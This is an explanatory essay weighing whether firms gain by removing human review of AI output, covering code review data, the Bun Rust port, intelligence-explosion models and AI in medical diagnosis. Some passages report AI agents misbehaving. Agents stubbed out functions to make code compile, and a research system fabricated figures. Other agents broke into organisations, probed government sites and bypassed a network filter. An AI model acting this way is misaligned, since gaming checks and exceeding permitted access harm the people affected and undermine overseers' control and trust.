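*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much more developers produce after they adopt AI tools. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, and three successive generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work on a task alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows the combined effect of all three on an average developer's output, except for the last row, which comes from app-store data.

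| Stage | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Writing | Commits | 2.8 times |
| Proposing a change | Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Working across projects | Projects touched | 1.5 times |
| Release | Releases | 1.3 times |
| Use | Use of new apps in their first three months | No increase |

Specification is missing from the table because GitHub keeps no count of decisions about what to build. The number of lines probably overstates the gain in writing code, since coding agents tend to write verbose code. The number of releases may understate the gain at the release stage, because a company that publishes an update every month can put three times as many changes into each one without publishing more often.

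Demirer and colleagues estimated the tools' effect by comparing each adopter with a similar developer exactly one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular tool without AI, because people may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, while developers who adopted supervised agents made 109% more. Most of the increase therefore appears to come from the agents, although the tools were not assigned at random and the data cover only public code.

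The app-store evidence is weaker because it only tracks totals over time. In four large marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps get almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't show which.

The 30% rise in releases is also weak evidence about full autonomy. It comes entirely from autocomplete and supervised agents, because the agents that work alone could not publish a release.

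### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. At each stage, work from the previous stage combines with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewers, while above 1, enough code could make up for almost any shortage of reviewers. They estimate σ at 0.25, which implies that extra code is of little use without extra reviewers.

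If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of incoming work can raise a stage's output by no more than a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when incoming work rises by 1%. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, infinitely many pull requests would produce only 1.26 times as many releases. If θ is 0.9, they would produce 2.15 times as many.

This limit applies as long as the later stage still requires the same human effort. A defector hopes to escape it by doing without that effort. The model can't show whether this would work, because it assumes that AI output which needs review is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. In reality, plenty of unreviewed code runs well, so the value of review should be measured rather than assumed.

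### A company that doubled its pull requests

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a mid-sized software firm that allowed human review to decline. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm, which the paper does not name, put no limit on spending for commercial AI tools.

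By April 2026 the company's average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. There were also more active developers, so total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. But there were only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

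People reviewed more pull requests at the end than at the start, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89. They commented on about 65, up from 39, and approved most of the others without comment. About 99 had no human review, up from 11.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that existed only to undo an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers rushed to fix bugs after merging AI-written code. These results are the best evidence in the defector's favour, but they have gaps. A company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the count misses defects that take a long time to appear and code that will be hard to modify later. The number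 of reversals per developer also rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, though the number of pull requests rose faster.

Lighter review probably increased output by less than the doubling suggests. Suppose the reviewers could not have handled more than those 211 pull requests. If the company had still reviewed 89% of pull requests, it could have processed at most 237 instead of 310, so relaxing the rule increased output by a factor of at most 1.31. If it had still required written comments as often as before, it could have processed at most 167, so relaxing that requirement increased output by a factor of at most 1.86. With more reviewers, either gain would have been smaller.

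To estimate how much of the doubling is due to AI, He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after adopting it, using coworkers whose AI use did not change that month to account for other changes at the company. This gives a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically clear. It is therefore more certain that AI raised output than by how much. The figures on review have no comparison group, and they come from one unusually keen company.

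### Review elsewhere

Other data suggest that human review is weakening in many places without any announcement. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use,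 so some of the difference reflects the kind of developer who chooses to run many agents.

Evidence on how long review takes is mixed. At the company with the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones. This may be because people give agents smaller and better-defined tasks.

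If this drift continues, a defector will gain less by dropping review, because its rivals will already have dropped much of theirs.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which AI did nearly all the work. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. In May 2026, he had AI agents translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. The job took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

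Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of its unreleased models, so this account is partly a company describing its own product. Some of it is easy to check, however. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer, which indicates that the new version is in everyday use.

Up to about 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days. None of it worked at that point. They spent most of the remaining time fixing some 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling, then getting its tests to pass.

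Those tests are the main reason the project suited autonomy, because an agent could use them to learn that it had made a mistake without asking anyone. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, and could run against either version. By Bun's count, the Linux version alone had to pass 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. The old program also defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide on features.

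Even so, the tests missed at least 19 faults, all of which Bun says it has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. The line carried out a necessary step as part of checking a result. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished program, so the step was left out too.

Sumner spent three hours planning the translation with the model, then watched the output for most of the 11 days. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, so he changed the instructions. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running. He was on the loop while the agents worked and in the loop for the decision to merge more than a million new lines at once.

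He compares the project with three engineers working by hand for about a year. A more useful comparison is with a team that uses the same agents but also has people read every line. At 400 lines an hour, a million lines take 2,500 hours, or about three working weeks for twenty reviewers. That would have roughly tripled the time to merge. But Anthropic's coding tool did not switch to the new version until 17 June, 34 days after the merge, so the reviewers could have read the code in that time without delaying the release.

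The expense is harder to avoid. At $100 an hour, the reading would have cost $250,000, while Bun puts the computing at about $165,000.

### When checking costs more than writing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a working paper from Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management, builds a general theory on this reversal, using two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on how long it takes to find out whether the work was right and on the wages of experts who can tell. When producing work becomes cheap, checking it becomes the scarce input, and for some tasks checking becomes too expensive to be worthwhile, though still technically possible.

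Catalini expects firms to release unchecked work rather than wait for experts to check it. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes what he calls the "Trojan Horse" externality, in which a firm keeps the profit from unverified agents while the risk spreads to everyone else. Automating junior jobs can worsen the shortage of expert checkers, because junior workers would have become those experts. His remedies include liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters. He also thinks firms that can vouch for their output will have a competitive advantage.

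The theory fits the company with the mandate fairly well, since its pull requests increased faster than its reviewers and the company merged them anyway. But the press release overstates the case by treating human biology as the limit on checking. Bun's tests did most of the checking, and nobody had to read a million lines of code. How far a firm can go without reviewers depends on what its automatic checks can detect.

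### Would the firm without reviewers win?

Suppose the accounting company's reviewers can review 100 changes a month and its AI can write 300. Each change brings in $2,000. One reviewed change in 500 causes a serious failure, compared with one unreviewed change in 100, and each failure costs the company $100,000 in repairs and refunds. With review, the company makes $180,000 a month. Without review, it makes $300,000 and also saves the reviewers' wages.

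Now suppose customers care about only 150 of those changes. If the company releases all 300 unreviewed, it makes nothing, because the other 150 bring in no money and still cause failures. If it releases only the useful 150 unreviewed, it makes $150,000, which is less than it made with review. A rival that hires 50% more reviewers can release the same 150 and make $270,000 before paying them. The app-store figures suggest that limited demand like this is common, at least for new consumer apps.

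Lost trust adds to the damage. If each failure drives away 1% of customers, the company releasing 300 unreviewed changes has three failures a month and loses about 31% of its customers in a year. With review it has one failure every five months and loses about 2%. But customers only leave over failures they notice, and a leak of private data may stay hidden for years.

The result depends most on the failure rate without review, which none of these studies measured. If there is demand for 150 changes, the defector makes as much as it did from its original 100 reviewed changes when one change in 125 fails. If AI review were as good as human review and the rate stayed at one in 500, the defector would make 1.5 times as much as before. That is a solid lead, but rivals could match it by trusting the same AI reviewer.

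### What a test can settle

Automatic checks work best on tasks where somebody can state the right answer in advance, such as translating a program into another programming language or making it run faster without changing what it does. For an invoice export, a test can confirm that the totals match and that the file opens.

Tests can't show whether customers wanted tax in a separate column. They also won't show that the export exposes salaries to junior staff unless somebody anticipated the problem. If an AI misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, the tests will probably contain the same mistake. A person who knows the customers may spot it in a minute, which is more useful than spending an hour looking for typing errors.

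A sensible rival therefore keeps people for the specification and for changes where a mistake could do serious damage, and lets machines check the rest. A competitor that removes people entirely has its best chance of gaining an advantage in work like the Bun port, where tests can check nearly everything, but human supervision is also cheapest there. If Sumner's 11 days cost $1,000 each, leaving him out would have cut the bill by about 6%, from $176,000 to $165,000.

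## AI research

A company that does AI research faster than its rivals ends up with better AI, which it can use to write software, break into networks or do more AI research. A lead in AI research could therefore spread to other domains, unlike a lead in porting programs or shooting down rockets.

Much of AI research resembles software development. Agents write most of the code, and researchers can often measure automatically whether a change makes a model cheaper to train. But research has no equivalent of the old program that defined the right answer in the Bun port, so someone has to decide which changes are worth trying and whether a good result means what it seems to mean.

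### Where a research cycle waits

A team might suspect that its model would learn more from the same computing power if it saw the training examples in a different order. The team first picks this idea over others. Then someone writes the code and uses the company's chips to train a few small models with and without the change. Finally, someone judges whether the difference is real and would also appear in a model thousands of times larger.

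Choosing the idea and judging the results depend mainly on people, while writing the code depends on them less and less. Experiments are delayed because many teams share the available computing power, and they take time to run because each step of a training run builds on the one before.

Suppose people need a day to choose the idea and a day to judge the results, an agent needs half a day to write the code, and the experiments run for four days. An AI that made both decisions in minutes would cut the cycle from 6.5 days to about 4.5, making it 1.4 times as fast. If the experiments took only half a day, the same change would cut the cycle from three days to one. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a full training run can take three months or more, in which case saving two days would shorten the cycle by only about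 2%.

Even these figures overstate the defector's advantage, because researchers usually plan the next experiment while the last one runs. If another experiment is always ready, chips that can handle 100 experiments a week will run 100 whether people or AI choose them, so the defector gains only by choosing better. If one in ten experiments chosen by people leads to an improvement, but only one in twelve chosen by AI does, removing the people loses nearly two improvements a week. Choosing well matters a great deal because experiments can use most of a lab's research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models it released.

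Researchers name much the same limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could produce any number of ideas, and that the real difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad. A scientist at a leading AI company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could evaluate their own answers.

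Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they spoke before the progress of 2026. Their answers are more useful as a list of possible limits than as a guide to which matters most.

### How much runs without people

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe this category as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, so people are still on the loop. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

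If that 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time and Claude now did it instantly, Anthropic's research would run at most 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Without it, agents would presumably have failed at many of those tasks, in addition to the ones they failed even with help.

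Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested judgment more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work the interviewed researchers had expected to be hardest.

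AI is also getting better at choosing what to do next in research. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at this 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. An average win rate can hide such mistakes, which matter more when nobody is there to notice them.

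### Seven levels of human involvement

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test full autonomy most directly in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from searching the literature to a finished paper. They ran it on ten small machine-learning topics under seven arrangements, which differed in where a human expert gave advice or approval. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

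| Where human input went in | Valid papers (of 10) | Accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Literature, experiment design, final check | 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Literature, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis, draft, final check | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Boundaries between phases (eight stages) | 7 | 3 | 4.9 |
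| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.2 |

As a share of valid papers, full autonomy got 25% accepted, six targeted decisions got 87.5%, and input at every stage got 50%.

One research task was to compare eight ways of testing a model on small amounts of data. The unattended system wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods gave exactly the same result, zero error, so the paper couldn't show which was best. The numbers were real measurements, and the system's check for invented figures passed them. In the version with six human decisions, the advice included making sure the methods produced different results, and they did.

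Early advice made the experiments feasible, and late advice kept the claims in line with the evidence. Neither was enough alone, and even careful editing cannot make up for a failed experiment.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, extra attempts only partly made up for the lack of advice. They ran the unattended system three times on each topic and kept the best paper, which raised the number accepted to three out of ten, still well short of seven. The extra runs were cheap, at $3 to $15 each, so a defector could easily do the same. When they also removed the check for invented figures, five papers passed, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. A defector that judged its system by acceptance alone would have counted this as an improvement.

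The exact numbers warrant caution. The human input was scripted, and a script can contain better advice than a busy researcher would give. The paper's table lists six interventions for the best arrangement, but its text mentions 19. For the one topic the paper describes in detail, the score comes from the system's own final check, which was also one of the steps that received the scripted advice. The gap was much smaller in a separate test across 25 topics that graded only the experiments, where the six-decision version scored 0.65 and the unattended one 0.60.

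The poor result for step-by-step oversight is also less certain than it looks. It received the same advice at the same six points, plus approvals elsewhere, most of them just "go ahead". Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise. With only ten topics, the difference between seven papers and five could easily be luck. The gap between seven and two is harder to attribute to luck, at least for the model they used, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI has since replaced.

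### The feedback condition

If later models no longer need human advice, AI could do all of the research, and each improvement in AI would also improve the AI doing the research. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as prominent academics, so they know the work well, though some have a commercial stake in it.

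They concentrate on software, which includes algorithms, training data and code, because a company can put better software to use almost immediately while new chip factories take years. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Progress per unit of time is then

A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β how much harder further progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out. When AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice the labour, because a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E therefore grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth of A is proportional to

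A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if the ratio λ/β, usually written r, is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues rely on, estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. In two of the areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, in one case as low as 0.38. They also measured research labour crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each area.

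Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. A doubling now takes about 4.5 months, so the next would take 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

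The projection assumes full automation from the first day and no other bottleneck. It doesn't include a rival that requires human approval, but we can add one whose staff spend two weeks in each doubling checking the new system before the next round of research begins. Early on, this hardly matters, because a doubling takes five months instead of 4.5. But the ninth doubling takes only 15 days without checking, so the extra two weeks make it take nearly twice as long.

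The rival finishes its ninth doubling about four months after the defector. When the defector finishes its ninth, the rival is only halfway through its sixth, so the defector's software is about eleven times as good by this measure. If r were exactly 1, every doubling would keep taking 4.5 months, and after the same 17 months the defector would be ahead by a factor of only 1.3. The two-week check could therefore leave a company slightly behind or far behind, depending on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

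The check may still be worth making. Chan and colleagues warn that a flawed system could "poison" the development of its successors, and a defector that skipped every check would build each new system on the previous one's mistakes.

### Why the loop was not yet self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and a product above 1 would mean that it is.

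The first parameter is the return to research effort, which is the ratio r measured against all research inputs together. It is set to about 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The third, estimated at about 6.5, converts better algorithms into points on that index.

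The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least about 15% more productive overall.

The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the staff's estimate is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% a point over the same range.

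The argument is reasonable, but the margin is thin. If the return to research were 1.4, the average of the estimates behind the tenfold projection, the threshold would drop to 11%. At 1.9 it would be 8%, and a real fourfold gain would already exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent jump. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight the whole fourfold increase, each recent point would be worth 19%.

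Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns are probably rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. One sign is that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to running coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. This means the company very likely thinks the agents are useful, although it might be overestimating them.

### Computing power and elapsed time

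A shortage of AI labour is unlikely to stop the loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI uses all of this capacity for research.

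Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If 5,000 people had to check the work of 20 million AIs doing research, each person would face 4,000 days' worth of work every day, far more than anyone could approve. But the AIs would propose far more experiments than the chips could run. Most proposals would have to wait, and people would need to approve only the experiments that got computing time.

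How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what works in huge models from tiny ones, a fixed stock of chips can support a lot of progress. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, such as a hundredth, the same chips can run fewer experiments as those training runs grow. In that case, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for better data, which only the AI companies have.

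A related problem is that some improvements work well only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. With T at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to benefit from the better algorithms.

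The real relationship is surely less extreme, but even a weak version could break the feedback condition. Companies were rapidly adding chips during past progress, so some of what looks like better software may have depended on the chips. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, discussed below, the research organisation Forethought (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, lowering the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.95. Because r would then be below 1, progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought concedes that this could "very plausibly" block an intelligence explosion, even though it generally expects one to be possible.

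The time it takes to train a model is a separate constraint. The ninth doubling in the projection takes about 15 days, but a large training run now takes three months or more. Companies could partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training or by finding methods that need less training, but nobody knows how much time either would save.

AI may speed up only some kinds of research. Agents are best at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making the code that runs on each chip more efficient. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to do the remaining research.

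### Skills that lack data

Even a successful feedback loop might produce AI that is very good at AI research but mediocre at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue.

An AI agent that changes a training program can test within hours whether the new model scores better, and can repeat this thousands of times, while an agent that advises a factory manager may wait months for evidence that its advice was any good. Under Goodhart's law, a measure also stops being a reliable guide once people start optimising for it, so a lab that lets AI improve whatever its benchmarks can measure may get excellent benchmark scores but little that a hospital or a factory could use.

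Forethought argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it or confine it to AI research. Today's models need so many examples that collecting the data to automate every job could take years or decades. But AIs doing research inside a data centre could invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then gather enough data for most jobs in a few months.

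The argument relies on a learning method being more general than the models trained with it. A network that has learned chess is useless at Go, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program used the same learning method to master both. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used for text and now also handles sound and images. Similarly, people evolved to hunt and gather, but some have learned to do string theory.

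These examples show that learning methods can transfer, but most don't show transfer to domains where data are scarce. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who had won. Text, sound and images are available in vast quantities. Of these examples, only humans learn quickly from little data, and nobody has yet built a machine that does so across all domains. Forethought may well be right that very capable AI researchers would find a way, but the existing record doesn't establish it.

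Some data also don't exist yet. Even a perfect learner that needed only 50 examples of how a bridge coating holds up after five years would have to wait five years if nobody had kept records.

Data could run short within AI research too. Forethought calls one version of this a "paradigm tax". Models understand the transformer because people have written many explanations of it and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such explanations or programs will exist for it, and the next model may understand its own field less well than the last one did. Improving data quality also becomes harder once AI surpasses the human experts who now produce much of the data.

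Forethought thinks these problems would slow each step without changing whether it is faster than the one before. If every doubling took 50% longer, the tenfold acceleration would arrive after about 26 months instead of 17. This assumes the problems slow every step by the same proportion. If each new generation of methods were harder to learn than the last, the delays would grow and could cancel the acceleration.

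### The training pauses of 2026

Companies that gave their agents a lot of freedom in 2026 lost research time when the agents misused that freedom. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

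The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

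A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. In the example of a cycle with a three-month training run, dropping human decisions saved about 2%, so one such pause would cancel nearly two years of savings. The companies could reduce the loss by using some of their chips for other work in the meantime. But a pause sets a company back further as research speeds up. If a doubling took 15 days, as at the end of the projection, a company would lose almost an entire doubling in two weeks without training, and a rival that had kept its agents under better control could use the time to catch up.

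## Medical diagnosis and prescribing

In some experiments on medical diagnosis, AI alone scored higher than doctors who used it, whereas in AI research people still improve the results when they step in at the right points. Clinics can't simply replace doctors with AI on the basis of these experiments, because the law generally lets only licensed people diagnose patients and prescribe drugs.

### Doctors, AI and the two together

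*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better. Tasks that involved making a decision showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, did significantly better. Diagnosis is a decision, and AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so there may now be more medical tasks on which people working with AI do worse than the AI alone.

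The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with the usual reference sources or with those plus GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial rules out a large benefit to the physicians but not a modest one. GPT-4's lead over the physicians without AI was also uncertain and could be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points.

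Nobody tested why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Written cases also overstate the AI's ability, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the facts that matter.

Doctors working with AI did better in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that compared its opinion with theirs and commented on the differences. They scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 90%, which was not clearly better than clinicians and GPT-4 together. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on deciding what to do next in a case. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.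 The loss in the 2024 trial is therefore not inevitable, but even in these later trials, adding a doctor did not measurably improve on the AI alone.

Most trials in real clinics don't test AI working alone. In Nairobi, researchers from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health followed nearly 40,000 visits in 2025. Clinicians whose software warned them about likely mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. This cut the number of readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%, but a radiologist still looked at every image. Both studies are good evidence for giving clinicians AI, but they don't show what would happen without the clinicians.

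### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how good advice can lead to worse decisions. In its model, a doctor and an AI each use a set of clues to estimate a quantity such as a patient's risk of a stroke. If the doctor knew exactly how the AI's evidence overlapped with her own, hearing its opinion would never make her decisions worse on average. But people often treat a second opinion as independent when it isn't. A doctor who has read a blood test and then hears an AI recommendation based on the same test may count that evidence twice.

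The model measures evidence by its precision, τ, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let τ0 be the precision of what everybody knows about such patients in advance, τH that of the doctor's own evidence and τA that of the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The expected squared error is then

1/(τ0 + τH) for the doctor alone,

1/(τ0 + τA) for the AI alone, and

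1/T + 2λτA/T² for a doctor who double-counts, with T = τ0 + τH + τA.

Suppose general knowledge is worth 10 clues, the doctor has 10 more, and 10 clues have a precision of 1. The table compares an AI with 10 clues to one with 20. In both cases, the doctor already knows 40% of the AI's clues.

| Who makes the estimate | Error if the AI has 10 clues | Error if the AI has 20 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
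| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Doctor with AI, double-counting | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Doctor with AI, combining correctly | 0.412 | 0.327 |

When the AI is only as good as the doctor, a doctor who uses it does better than either would alone, even if she double-counts the clues they share. Once the AI has more than about 17 clues, it does better without her. The pair does worse as the overlap between their clues grows. If the doctor already knows over half of the AI's clues, using a weak AI leaves her worse off than using none. If she knows over three quarters (for these values of τ0 and τH), the pair never does better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is.

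A doctor who combines the evidence correctly always removes some of the AI's error, but in the right-hand column she removes only 2%, and her time costs money. She would remove about 6% if the AI listed its clues instead of giving only its conclusion, because she could then use all 22 different clues they have between them.

A doctor adds far more to an AI's diagnosis when she sees things the AI can't. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

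Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That seems too strong, since the AI can pass the threshold only if enough of the evidence exists in a form it can read. Abdominal tenderness, for example, isn't recorded until somebody examines the patient. Double-counting also fits the 2024 trial poorly, because the physicians' scores hardly moved when they had GPT-4, which looks more like ignoring good advice than counting it twice.

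### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than any other American state in letting AI prescribe. Its first pilot covers renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Perrone (2026) describes the process in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The patient proves their identity on a website run by the company Doctronic. A chatbot checks the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

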